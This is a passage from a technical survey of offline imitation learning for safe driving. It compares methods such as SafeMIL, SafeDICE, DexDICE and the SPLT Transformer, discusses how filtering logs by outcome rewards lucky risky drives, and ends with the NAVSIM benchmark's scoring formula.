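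The scores did not separate good driving from bad very sharply. Driving that earned less than a quarter of the maximum reward had an average leverage of 0.72, compared with 0.85 for expert driving. The formula may be part of the reason, because a single very strange state raises r_max and pushes all the other scores towards 1. In the example above, raising the largest error from 2.1 to 20.1 would raise the leverage of 0.8 to 0.98.

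Still, the scores ranked the driving in the right order. An older method, which assumes that the dominant pattern in the data is the expert's, scored expert driving below bad driving when there were 2,500 bad pairs and 600 labelled ones.

A person steered the radio-controlled car for ten drives, which produced 4,010 pairs. Lee and colleagues labelled half of these pairs as good and mixed the rest with 1,170 pairs from under-trained policies, including some collisions with walls. The car ran at constant speed, and its score was the number of steps it drove divided by the human driver's 400. The two-state version scored 0.81, or about 323 steps, compared with 0.72 for MixGAIL and 0.68 for GAIL. MixGAIL had no true labels this time and treated good unlabelled driving as bad.

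The track differed from the one the person had driven on, but the policies practised on it during training, so the experiment did not test them on an unfamiliar road. There was no other traffic. The experiment shows that leverage can help a small car stay on a track, but it does not test following distance, speed or right of way.

### Similar actions, or actions that lead somewhere good

Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, also starts from a few good drives but works offline. A discriminator d learns to distinguish the labelled drives from the unlabelled pool. The pool contains good driving too, so the discriminator's loss corrects for an assumed share of it, a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Without this correction, the discriminator would learn to reject some of the driving that the policy should copy.

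*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the weight of an unlabelled state-action pair as 1 / (1 − d). A pair with d = 0.9 counts ten times, and one with d = 0.1 counts 1.1 times.

Yue and colleagues object that this discards useful driving merely because no expert did the same. Suppose a car has drifted to half a metre from the verge and its driver steers gently back. If the labelled drivers never drifted, the correction resembles nothing in their data and gets a low weight. The policy then learns little about how to recover when it drifts itself.

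Their method, ILID, evaluates an action by the states that follow it. A discriminator that takes only states as input detects when an unlabelled trajectory enters a state typical of the experts, and ILID keeps up to K of the steps that led there. If the drifting car takes two seconds to return to the middle of its lane, at ten steps a second, a K of at least 20 keeps the whole correction in the training data. The policy clones these extra steps only in states that the experts did not visit, so the steps do not conflict with the experts' own actions.

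ILID had the highest score on 20 of 21 test tasks, which included simulated walking robots, mazes and robot arms. In the smallest maze, with one expert trajectory and 1,000 poor ones, it scored 72 out of 100, compared with 22 for discriminator-weighted cloning. On the remaining task, which used a hopping robot, discriminator-weighted cloning scored 78 and ILID scored 69. ILID's performance improved as K increased and then levelled off, which supports the idea that the steps leading back to familiar states are worth copying.

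None of these tasks involved driving, and the scores measured reward, not safety. That matters more for ILID than for a method based on similarity, because ILID can select actions that lead back to an expert state even if they are unsafe. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and returns to the lane, ILID could select the overtaking along with harmless corrections, whereas discriminator-weighted cloning would probably give it a low weight. ILID also needs some overlap between the states in the good drives and those in the pool, because it counts back from the shared states.

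### Comparing bags of bad and unlabelled drives

*SafeMIL* instead uses a few trajectories labelled as non-preferred, which earn high reward but break the safety limits, and a larger unlabelled pool of safe and unsafe ones. The aim is to learn a cost for each step, although nobody has marked which steps were unsafe.

Training the cost to rank a known bad drive above a random drive from the pool is the obvious idea. But if only a tenth of the pool is good, nine comparisons in ten are between two bad drives. *SafeMIL* therefore compares bags of K trajectories each, drawn at random with repeats allowed. One bag contains only known bad drives and the other comes from the pool. If a is the share of good drives in the pool, the second bag contains at least one of them with probability

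1 − (1 − a)^K

For a = 0.1 and K = 8, the chance of drawing at least one good drive is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. For K = 128 it is almost 100%, because the chance of drawing no good drive is about one in 700,000.

A network outputs a learned cost ĉ between 0 and 1 for each pair of state and action. A bag's score is the average, over its trajectories, of the total learned cost, with later steps discounted slightly. Writing S_bad and S_pool for the two scores, the ranking loss is

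−log [ exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_pool)) ]

The loss is 0.69 if both bags score the same, and falls to 0.13 if the bad bag scores 3 and the other 1. To reduce the loss over many random bags, the network has to assign high costs to steps that are more common in the bad drives than in the pool. Learning about individual members from labels on groups is called multiple instance learning.

*SafeMIL* proves that the bad bag has the higher score with probability 1 − (1 − a)^K, assuming that all bad trajectories have similar cost. This assumption doesn't hold on the road, where a drive with a head-on collision has a much higher cost than one with a little speeding.

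Suppose instead that bad drives cost 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, that good drives cost 10, and that a is still 0.1. The bad bag then has the higher true cost roughly 73% of the time with K = 8 and 99% of the time with K = 128. So large bags can still work, because they average out the differences between bad drives. But they make the ranking worse if the labelled drives are milder than the bad drives in the pool. If the labelled drives cost only 150 on average, the pool's average of 181 is higher, and larger bags produce the wrong ranking more consistently.

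Once the costs are learned, the policy trains by weighted behaviour cloning on the pool, and each trajectory has the weight

w = exp(−C / β)

where C is its total learned cost and β = 0.5 in the experiments. A trajectory with C = 0.2 has a weight of 0.67, and one with C = 2 has a weight of 0.018, so the first counts 37 times as much. A smaller β would make the difference larger. A simpler alternative, weighting each step by 1 − ĉ, worked about equally well on the two tasks where the team tried it.

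### What SafeMIL achieved on six tasks

The experiments used 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task from the DSRL data, without their rewards and costs. The six tasks involve controlling robots, not road driving. In three, simulated robots walk or swim as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a simple robot circles an area, moves between goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards.

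Each cost below is the learned policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so zero means equally safe and lower is better. "Ranking without bags" compares single trajectory segments from the two sets, then uses the result to weight behaviour cloning.

| Task | Cloning the pool | Discriminator-weighted cloning | Ranking without bags | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
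|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks, by a wide margin on the three with speed limits, and its rewards were close to or above the reference policy's. On the circling task, ranking without bags was much safer than SafeMIL. On the button task, SafeMIL was no better than cloning the whole pool, although the uncertainty is large. Its average cost on that task was below the reference, but in the worst fifth of its runs the cost was 97 above the reference.

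The discriminator-weighted version in this test learned from bad drives instead of good ones. It was less safe than plain cloning on five of the six tasks.

The data also made the problem easier than a real driving log would. The bad trajectories came from the highest-cost quarter of the dataset and the good ones from the lowest-cost quarter. On the walking task, for example, good trajectories had an average cost of 12 and bad ones 325. The pool contained nothing in between, so it had no borderline cases such as a driver who speeds a little but otherwise drives well.

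### Density ratios and SafeDICE

SafeDICE (Jang et al., 2023) uses the same two kinds of data as SafeMIL but does not learn a cost function. It estimates how much more common each state-action pair is in good driving than in the pool, and uses this density ratio to weight the cloning loss.

Nobody has labelled the good driving, but SafeDICE can work it out by subtraction. Let b be the share of bad driving in the pool. Let q be the frequency of a given pair in the labelled bad drives, divided by its frequency in the pool. A discriminator trained to distinguish the two datasets provides an estimate of q. If the pool is a mixture of good and bad driving, the ratio for good driving is

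g = (1 − bq) / (1 − b)

Suppose b is 0.5. A pair that is equally common in the bad drives and the pool has q = 1 and g = 1. If a pair is a quarter as common in the bad drives as in the pool, g = 1.75. If it is twice as common, g = 0, because all its occurrences are in the bad half of the pool.

The full weights also depend on where an action leads. SafeDICE trains another network, ν, to make the reweighted data consistent with what a single policy could produce. Without this, the weights might favour states that the policy could reach only through actions they had suppressed. With γ as the discount on future steps, the weight is

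w = exp(log g + γν(s′) − ν(s))

where s′ is the next state. An action therefore counts for more if it leads to a state from which good driving can continue.

The formula for g has two weaknesses. It requires an estimate of b. If the true value is 0.5 but the user sets 0.3, an action that only bad drivers take gets a g of 0.57 instead of 0. The formula also assumes that the labelled drives represent all the bad driving in the pool. If none of them includes driving through a red light, for example, q = 0 for that action. With b = 0.5, g is 2, the highest value possible.

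Burnwal and colleagues, who also developed SafeMIL, criticise SafeDICE for assuming that the pool contains only low-cost and high-cost trajectories, with nothing in between. They suggest that this may be why it performed much like plain cloning in most of their tests with mixed costs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE clearly improved on plain cloning on only two of the six tasks in the SafeMIL tests, where the pool did contain just those two groups.

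One could also label drives of both kinds. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, give each pair a score that rises with its density ratio in the good drives and falls with its ratio in the bad ones:

score = log(good / pool) − α log(bad / pool)

The policy stays close to the good drivers' behaviour and away from the bad drivers'. As long as the bad drives count no more than the good ones (α ≤ 1), the optimisation remains convex, which makes it much easier to solve. With this score, an action no longer passes just because it is missing from the bad drives. It must also resemble the actions in the good drives.

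### OSIL and the cost of what comes next

Burnwal and colleagues designed OSIL for a pool of trajectories with low, medium and high costs. Like SafeMIL, it learns a cost by ranking known bad trajectories above those from the pool, but it compares one pair at a time. An extra loss pulls together the network's representations of steps from the same short segment, so the steps just before a violation tend to have similar costs to the violation. Without this extra loss, costs were significantly higher across the six tasks.

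OSIL also trains a second network, the cost critic, to estimate the total cost that will follow an action. The policy minimises

cloning loss + α × estimated future cost

so it is not limited to giving recorded actions more or less weight. If the recorded driver brakes late for a bend and the critic expects trouble, the policy can learn to brake earlier. This flexibility is also a risk, because the critic may be wrong about actions that nobody in the data took. The cloning loss limits how far the policy strays.

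The penalty α depends on the average difference in estimated future cost between the policy's chosen actions and the recorded ones. It is about 2.7 times its base value when the policy's actions cost 1 more on average, and about 0.37 times when they cost 1 less.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six tasks as SafeMIL and report that it beat the best competing method on average cost by a factor of nearly 2.8. The competitors included SafeDICE and discriminator-weighted cloning but not SafeMIL. As they reduced the number of bad trajectories on the circling task from 50 to 5, OSIL became gradually less safe but still did better than the others. OSIL assumes that every drive in the pool earns high reward, which would not be true of a log full of hesitant drivers.

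### Ten safe drives and ten fast ones

Neither SafeMIL nor OSIL has MetaDrive results, but *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods of this kind on all nine MetaDrive tasks. Its own method, also called DexDICE, uses two small labelled sets, one of safe drives that may be slow and one of fast drives that may be unsafe. The rest of the data is unlabelled. This suits driving because it is easier to find a careful driver and a fast driver than one who is reliably both.

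DexDICE first trains a discriminator to distinguish the safe drives from the pool. It then sets a cut-off that rejects less than a fraction κ (usually 1%) of the pairs in the safe drives. Pairs that score above the cut-off make up the safe region. Finally, it trains the policy to match the fast drivers' behaviour as closely as possible without leaving this region.

Suppose the safe drivers take a certain bend at 30 km/h nine times in ten and at 50 km/h once. A method that matches how often they choose each speed will mostly take it at 30. DexDICE allows both speeds, so if the fast drivers prefer 50, it can take the bend at 50 every time. The final policy again comes from weighted cloning. The weights are like SafeDICE's, except that they are higher for driving that resembles the fast drivers' and for driving inside the safe region.

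In the MetaDrive tests, each method had to stay within a single cost limit of 20 or 40, depending on the task. The averages for SafeDICE, the tuned version of DexDICE, and CDT with recorded rewards and costs are calculated from Seo and colleagues' results for each task.

| Method | Information used in training | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10 fast drives | 0.76 | 1.68 | 1 of 9 |
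| Discriminator-weighted cloning | 10 fast and 10 safe drives | 0.74 | 1.69 | 0 of 9 |
| SafeDICE | unsafe drives and fast drives | 0.58 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 |
| CDT, inferred labels | 10 fast and 10 safe drives, plus the pool | 0.23 | 0.04 | 9 of 9 |
| CDT, recorded labels | all rewards and costs | 0.45 | 0.04 | 9 of 9 |
| DexDICE, κ = 0.01 | 10 fast and 10 safe drives, plus the pool | 0.50 | 0.69 | 7 of 9 |
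| DexDICE, best κ for each task | the same | 0.53 | 0.58 | 9 of 9 |

Discriminator-weighted cloning did badly partly because its "expert" drives were the fast ones, and on eight of the nine tasks most fast drives in the data were unsafe. With labels inferred from just 20 drives, CDT stayed safe but earned only about half as much reward as it did with the recorded labels.

DexDICE earned more than twice as much reward as CDT with inferred labels but exceeded the cost limit on mediumsparse (1.29) and hardmean (1.76). These figures are not comparable with earlier MetaDrive results. For example, Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of 0.80 for CDT, which differs from CDT's cost in this comparison by more than the choice of limits can explain.

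Seo and colleagues found that SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20 of the 38 DSRL tasks, including six of the nine in MetaDrive. They attribute this to gaps in the unsafe examples, the weakness illustrated by the case q = 0. In the table comparing the two methods, DexDICE stayed within the limit on 36 tasks, but Seo and colleagues chose the best of six values of κ for each task after seeing the test results. With κ fixed at 0.01, DexDICE stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, which is a fairer figure to compare with SafeDICE's 18. The methods also received different data, since SafeDICE received unsafe drives and fast ones, while DexDICE received safe drives, fast drives and the pool.

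Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy confined to the estimated safe region will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe state. The trained policy has no such guarantee, because it gives every action some probability. The proof assumes that everything in the safe drives is safe. In the benchmark, a drive counts as safe if its total cost is below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. The ten "safe" drives may therefore contain dozens of violations, and the estimated safe region may include them.

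In the most realistic test, the demonstrations came from a person who steered a wheeled robot past two obstacles 114 times, including ten deliberately aggressive runs and ten deliberately cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in 17 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from only the cautious runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten trials are too few to establish safety, since a robot that failed one run in four would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten.

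## Drives that were risky but ended well

Most of the methods described so far label a drive safe if nothing bad happened in it, even though that depends partly on luck. A policy that learns to copy a risky drive that ended well may crash when it takes the same risks.

### Removing the crashes but not the risk

Suppose 200 drivers come up behind a tractor just before a blind bend. Half overtake, with a 10% risk of a head-on crash, and half wait, with no risk. Ten of the overtakers crash. A filter that discards those ten drives leaves 90 overtakers and 100 waiters, so a policy cloned from the remaining drives overtakes 90/190 = 47% of the time and crashes in 4.7% of cases. Without the filter, it would overtake half the time and crash in 5% of cases.

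The filter has so little effect because the 90 overtakers it keeps did exactly what the ten it removes did, but the bend happened to be clear. The effect would be even smaller if crashes were rarer. If only one blind overtake in a thousand ended in a crash, a clone trained on the filtered drives would overtake almost exactly half the time.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a general version of this. For a single decision, imitating only the successes raises the success rate by the fraction

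(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²

Here the two success rates are 90% and 100%, so the mean is 95%, the standard deviation is 5%, and the relative gain is (5/95)² = 0.28%, which raises the success rate from 95% to 95.26%. Russo also proves that this kind of filtering can never lower the success rate. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it does not conflict with the MetaDrive task on which cloning only the safe drives raised the cost. The result also provides a simple way to check the filter without driving a car. If the filtered clone behaves almost like the unfiltered one, the filter has had almost no effect.

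Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the procedure converges to the best behaviour available among the actions in the original data. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of overtaking by 0.9, so the policy needs 28 rounds before it overtakes less than 5% of the time. Each round needs new drives by the latest policy, because filtering the same log again removes nothing once the crashes are gone. At 200 drives a round, the 28 rounds would involve about 126 crashes.

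The unfiltered log is enough to show that waiting is safer, because drivers who overtook crashed ten times in a hundred and those who waited never crashed. But this comparison uses the average outcome of each action, and the filter deletes the crashes it depends on.

### Asking for the best outcome

Keeping only the drives with the best outcomes is worse than removing those with bad outcomes. If the drivers who overtake without crashing also arrive first, a policy cloned from the fastest tenth of the drives will always overtake. It will crash 10% of the time, twice as often as a clone of the whole log.

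*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this bias. One action earns 10 or −10 and the other earns 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The second action is better both on average (5 versus 0) and in the worst case (4 versus −10).

Now train a Decision Transformer, which is the Constrained Decision Transformer without the cost budget, on data in which both actions are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it picks the first action when asked for a return (total reward) of 10 is

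(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Only the first action ever earned 10, so the policy always takes it and earns 0 on average. The Trajectory Transformer, a related method, makes the same mistake in another way. It predicts whole sequences of actions and their consequences, then follows the sequence with the highest return, even though it can't control how the rest of the world responds.

A target return of 6 instead of 10 would fix this example, but no single target suits every drive in traffic, because the return a careful driver can get depends on whether the lights are green and other cars give way.

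### Separate models of the driver and the world

Villaflor and colleagues address this problem with the SPLT Transformer (for "separated latent trajectory"), which learns two models from the same log. The driver model predicts the next action, and the world model predicts the next state, the reward and the remaining return.

The driver model and the world model are both variational autoencoders. During training, an encoder compresses a recorded stretch of driving into at most four binary variables, and a decoder uses them to reproduce the driver's actions or the world's responses. Nobody assigns meanings to the variables, but they are intended to come to represent choices such as tailgating or hanging back in the driver model, and events such as an oncoming car turning across the junction or going straight on in the world model.

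With four switches each, there are 16 driver behaviours and 16 world responses. At every step the program predicts what would follow from all 256 combinations. If R(i, j) is the predicted return for behaviour i and response j, it picks the behaviour according to

max over i of ( min over j of R(i, j) )

The method finds the worst outcome of each behaviour, chooses the behaviour whose worst outcome is best, carries out its first action and then plans again. The switches stay fixed for the whole prediction, so looking further ahead does not multiply the number of combinations. In the two-action example, the worst outcomes are −10 and 4, so the method picks the second action. On the blind bend it would wait, as long as the world model can generate an oncoming car.

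The rule doesn't account for probability. An action that earns 100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 3 in the remaining case ranks below an action that always earns 4.

### Results on a toy road and in CARLA

In the first test, a car followed another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the leading car braked as late as it could while still stopping just short of the 70-metre mark. Otherwise it sped away, and the follower could not tell in advance which would happen. The follower earned one point per metre and lost 100 for a crash. The training data, about 100,000 steps, came from controllers ranging from timid to so aggressive that they sometimes crashed.

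Villaflor and colleagues then used two benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. For NoCrash, they trained on 300,000 steps from one town and tested in dense traffic in another. For a modified version of the CARLA Leaderboard, which adds lane changes and highways, they used 1.2 million steps from a single autopilot program.

| Method | Toy road: reward | Toy road: runs without a crash | NoCrash: success rate | Leaderboard: score | Leaderboard: collisions per km |
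|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 | 4.6 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | – | – | 99.0% | 66.5 | 2.1 |
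| Best controller behind the data | 78.6 | 100% | 100% | 70.1 | 1.4 |

The bias is clear on the toy road. With the highest return in the data as its target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. When the target was changed to the best controller's average return, it never crashed but earned only 68.9, because it drove cautiously even when the road was clear. The SPLT Transformer nearly matched the best controller and has no target return to tune. A more aggressive search made the Trajectory Transformer crash in 8% of runs but raised its reward from 58.8 to 67.3, so choosing between the two search settings by reward would favor the one that caused crashes.

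The CARLA results are less clear. On NoCrash, the SPLT Transformer beat cloning by one percentage point, or three drives out of 300, which is less than the spread between its own training runs. Implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of searching for the worst case, was safer and faster. On the Leaderboard, the SPLT Transformer had well under half as many collisions as cloning. The Decision Transformer had slightly fewer still when given the high target that was supposed to make it reckless, but its results varied widely between runs. One autopilot produced all the data, so there may have been few successful gambles for the model to imitate when given a high target.

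In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) retested the method on two other CARLA towns. It had the best infraction score of all the learned policies, at 73.9% in the training town and 70.7% in a new one. But it often stood still, as one would expect from a rule that gives an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one. As a result, it completed only 37% of its routes in the training town and 48% in the new one, compared with 80% and 77% for cloning.

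### When selecting by outcome works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a bound for policies that condition on a target return. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the world does something other than its usual response. Let α be the share of recorded drives that reached the target, and H the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Then, with unlimited data and a target that falls by each reward as the policy earns it,

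target return − return actually earned ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If the world is fully predictable, ε is zero and the policy earns what the user asked for. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 12 × 10,000 = 120, which guarantees nothing because a drive can earn at most 100. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove essentially the same result for cloning the best-scoring fraction of trajectories, so filtering has the same problem.

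They also show that sometimes no choice of target helps. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but only 1% of drivers take it, while the rest take an action that succeeds 1% of the time. Half of the successes then come from the bad action, so a policy that imitates the successful drives will take the bad action half the time.

Even in a predictable world, a method that selects whole trajectories needs drives that are good from start to finish. If drivers handle each of ten junctions safely half the time, independently, only one drive in 1,024 is safe at all ten. A method that evaluates single steps can combine the safe parts of different drives.

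*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) identifies exactly which goals a policy of this kind can reach reliably. Given the drive so far, knowing that it reached the goal must tell us nothing more about how the world behaved. "Arrived without a crash" fails this test on the blind bend, because one in ten of all the overtakers met an oncoming car, but none of those left after filtering did, so blind bends always appear clear in the filtered log.

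Moderate selection can still help. Russo gives an example with 100 options: 99 are volatile and earn 0.5 on average, and one reliably earns about 0.9. Imitating the attempts that scored above a fairly high threshold favours the reliable option. If the threshold is too close to the maximum, the volatile options dominate, because only they produce extreme scores. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes estimating the target in unpredictable settings, for example by quantile regression, instead of taking it from the best recorded drive. In Villaflor and colleagues' example, though, every quantile above the 75th percentile is still 10.

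### Averaging out the luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into clusters of similar behaviour and labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster. Training rewards clusters that help predict the driver's actions and penalises those that help predict what the world does next, so that the clusters reflect the driver's behaviour rather than luck. Every blind overtake, including the 90 lucky ones, would then get the same label, which would reflect the 10% crash rate.

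On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for conditioning on the raw return. At Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80. In Li and colleagues' driving tests, ESPER was no safer than the Decision Transformer, with infraction scores of 56% and 57% respectively in the training town. Li and colleagues suspect this kind of training breaks down on long, complicated drives.

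The UNREST method avoids modelling the world. It uses two networks to predict the return for the rest of a drive. One uses everything up to the last action, and the other also uses the resulting state. A large difference between their predictions means that the return depends heavily on what just happened around the car. At those moments, UNREST drops the return label and clones the driver's actions. Elsewhere, the label includes only the reward up to the next uncertain moment. In the new town, UNREST completed 90% of its routes, with an infraction score of 63% against 47% for cloning.

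But a blind bend is an uncertain moment, so on the log with the tractor, UNREST would again overtake half the time. Li and colleagues' data came from CARLA's autopilot, a better driver to imitate at such moments.

More recent work tries to control for luck. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits the return into a part caused by the agent's actions and a part outside its control. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) removes much of the second part by exposing several attempts at a task to the same random events. Sakib tested the method on a language model doing simulated office work with tools that sometimes failed. It raised success at the end of training by an average of 5.1 percentage points but missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed.

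A simulator can replay a blind bend with the same oncoming car to compare overtaking with waiting, but a recording shows the result of only one choice. *Look Back* (2026) proposes world models that predict what a different action would have led to under the same random events, and shows how to build them without paired recordings. The gain depends on random events affecting the outcome more on their own than through their interaction with the driver's action. These effects are hard to separate on the blind bend, because an oncoming car harms only drivers who overtake.

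All these methods also need enough failures to learn from. If one blind overtake in a thousand ends in a crash, a log of a hundred blind overtakes has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case their average outcome looks perfect.

### Scoring near misses and margins

Scoring near misses and safety margins as well as crashes can help identify risky drives that ended well, because near misses and thin margins are far more common than crashes. This works well for tailgating, since the gap to the car in front is measurable throughout the drive, whether or not that car brakes.

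Removing drives with near misses works less well on the blind bend. Suppose that 20 of the 90 surviving overtakers forced an oncoming car to brake hard. Removing those 20 as well leaves 70 overtakers and 100 waiters, so the clone still overtakes 41% of the time. The 70 remain because they met no oncoming car and so had no near miss to score.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, developed a score called FutureRisk because some drives avoid a collision only when others "respond favorably". For each nearby road user it estimates how much time the driver needed to react and brake, and compares this with the timing of critical events such as hard braking, swerving or a collision. The individual risks Rⱼ combine into

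R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

The score is calculated only from what happened between the vehicles that were present. If the tractor was the only other vehicle, the score depends entirely on the interaction with it, no matter how blind the bend was.

Margins also need a cut-off below which a drive counts as risky. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), researchers agree only that very low values are dangerous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Extreme value theory, which *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews, estimates crash risk by fitting a curve to the smallest recorded margins and extending it to zero, the point of collision. The estimate depends on assumptions about the curve's shape, which are hard to check.

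One way to score the risk of overtaking near a bend is to compare how far the driver could see with how far they needed to see. If overtaking takes eight seconds and both the overtaking car and an oncoming car would be travelling at 25 metres per second, they would approach each other at 50 metres per second, so the driver needs to see 8 × 50 = 400 metres of clear road. A driver who could see only 150 metres took a risk and should be marked down, even if no car came. This calculation needs a log or map that shows how far the driver could see.

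The other way is to have a world model simulate the missing car, but a model trained on ordinary logs tends to generate safe outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests this on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Half a second before impact, two existing video models, Vista and GEM, generated the collision in 9% and 12% of cases. In the other cases, the car about to be hit might vanish or speed away, or the camera car might brake, contrary to the path it was given. A model trained on about 6,200 crash clips alongside routine driving generated the collision in 86% of cases.

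A search for the worst predicted future, like the SPLT Transformer's, is therefore only as cautious as its world model allows. Deleting the crashes from the log before training would remove the most useful training examples for that model. The new model was also useful for choosing actions. In six trials with a van and a pedestrian dummy, it favoured braking at every decision point after the dummy had started to cross, while Vista did so at 30% of them.

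The model would still produce many false alarms if it were used to score a whole log. It predicted collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident dataset and in at most 1% of clips from nuScenes, an ordinary driving dataset. At 1%, a log of 10,000 uneventful clips would produce 100 false alarms. Scoring a blind overtake is also harder than predicting a real crash half a second ahead, because the other car is usually in plain view by then, while in a blind overtake the model has to predict a car that never appeared.

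## Choosing good driving from records of human traffic

A car that records its own driving also records the vehicles around it. While it waits at a red light, its sensors may capture one driver turning left and another changing lanes, which are more useful examples to learn from than waiting. In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) trained a planner on the driving of both the recording car and the vehicles around it.

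Their data came from nuPlan, which contains 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Their planner was PLUTO, which proposes several paths and picks one. For each recorded scene, they discarded any surrounding vehicle that disappeared from view, strayed more than 50 metres from the recording car or stood outside the drivable area, like a car parked in a driveway. They then added up how much each remaining vehicle's heading θ changed from one time step to the next:

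h = Σ |θ(t) − θ(t − 1)|

Finally, they sampled one or two vehicles with probability proportional to exp(h / τ) and represented the scene from each vehicle's position so that PLUTO could learn to imitate that vehicle's driver.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours vehicles that turn. With τ = 0.5, a vehicle following a 40-degree bend (h = 0.7 radians) is four times as likely to be drawn as one going straight. With τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 1,100, and with an infinite τ every vehicle is equally likely to be drawn.

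None of these steps checks whether the driving is safe. A driver who swerves to 10 degrees left of straight ahead, then to 10 degrees right of it, and then straightens up has also turned through 40 degrees in total, and so has the same chance as the driver in the bend. Tailgaters on straight roads have a low chance, but so does everyone else there. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drivers may be unsafe and suggest screening them with temporal logic, which can express rules such as "whenever the gap falls below two seconds, it recovers within five".

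### Results with and without the other drivers

Sonmez and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult nuPlan scenarios in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Each cell below gives the overall score, then the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, both out of 100. The last three columns add one surrounding vehicle per scene.

| Training scenes | Recording car only | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | Every vehicle equally likely |
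|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 / 83.0 | 60.3 / 82.8 | 57.2 / 85.9 | 49.6 / 76.3 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 / 83.9 | 72.2 / 91.3 | 71.1 / 90.9 | 72.5 / 92.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 / 91.2 | 77.4 / 93.8 | 76.3 / 93.0 | 75.4 / 92.5 |

Adding the other drivers helped most with 10,000 scenes. Picking them at random worked as well as favouring the ones that turned, so the benefit at that size seems to come from having more drivers rather than from the selection rule. The rule mattered more with 1,000 scenes, where random picks made the policy much worse. With 100,000 scenes, the collision score improved by at most 2.5 points, or about seven scenarios.

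Some of these differences are probably noise, since the table has only one result for each setting. For example, adding two vehicles per scene instead of one raised the overall score from 60.3 to 65.7 with 1,000 scenes but lowered it from 72.2 to 66.7 with 10,000.

In Sonmez and colleagues' own figures, their method with a tenth of the scenes scored slightly higher than the full dataset on collisions (91.3 against 91.2) but lower on time to collision (82.6 against 84.0), although they write that it beat the full dataset on both.

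Training on unscreened drivers did little harm, which may be surprising given how many drivers in Waymo's recordings broke the three-second rule. One possible reason is that PLUTO simulates its candidate paths before choosing one and checks them for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, so it could learn a risky path from a bad driver and still reject it.

### How NAVSIM treats human faults

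Anyone who builds a benchmark from human driving must decide how to handle the drivers' mistakes. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, based on nuPlan recordings, and removed the scenes in which the human driver scored badly.

In NAVSIM, a policy receives the sensor data for one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program simulates the car following that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

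PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 for an at-fault collision with another road user and 0.5 for one with a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and TTC is 0 if the car's time to collision ever falls below a threshold. C measures comfort. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could safely cover.

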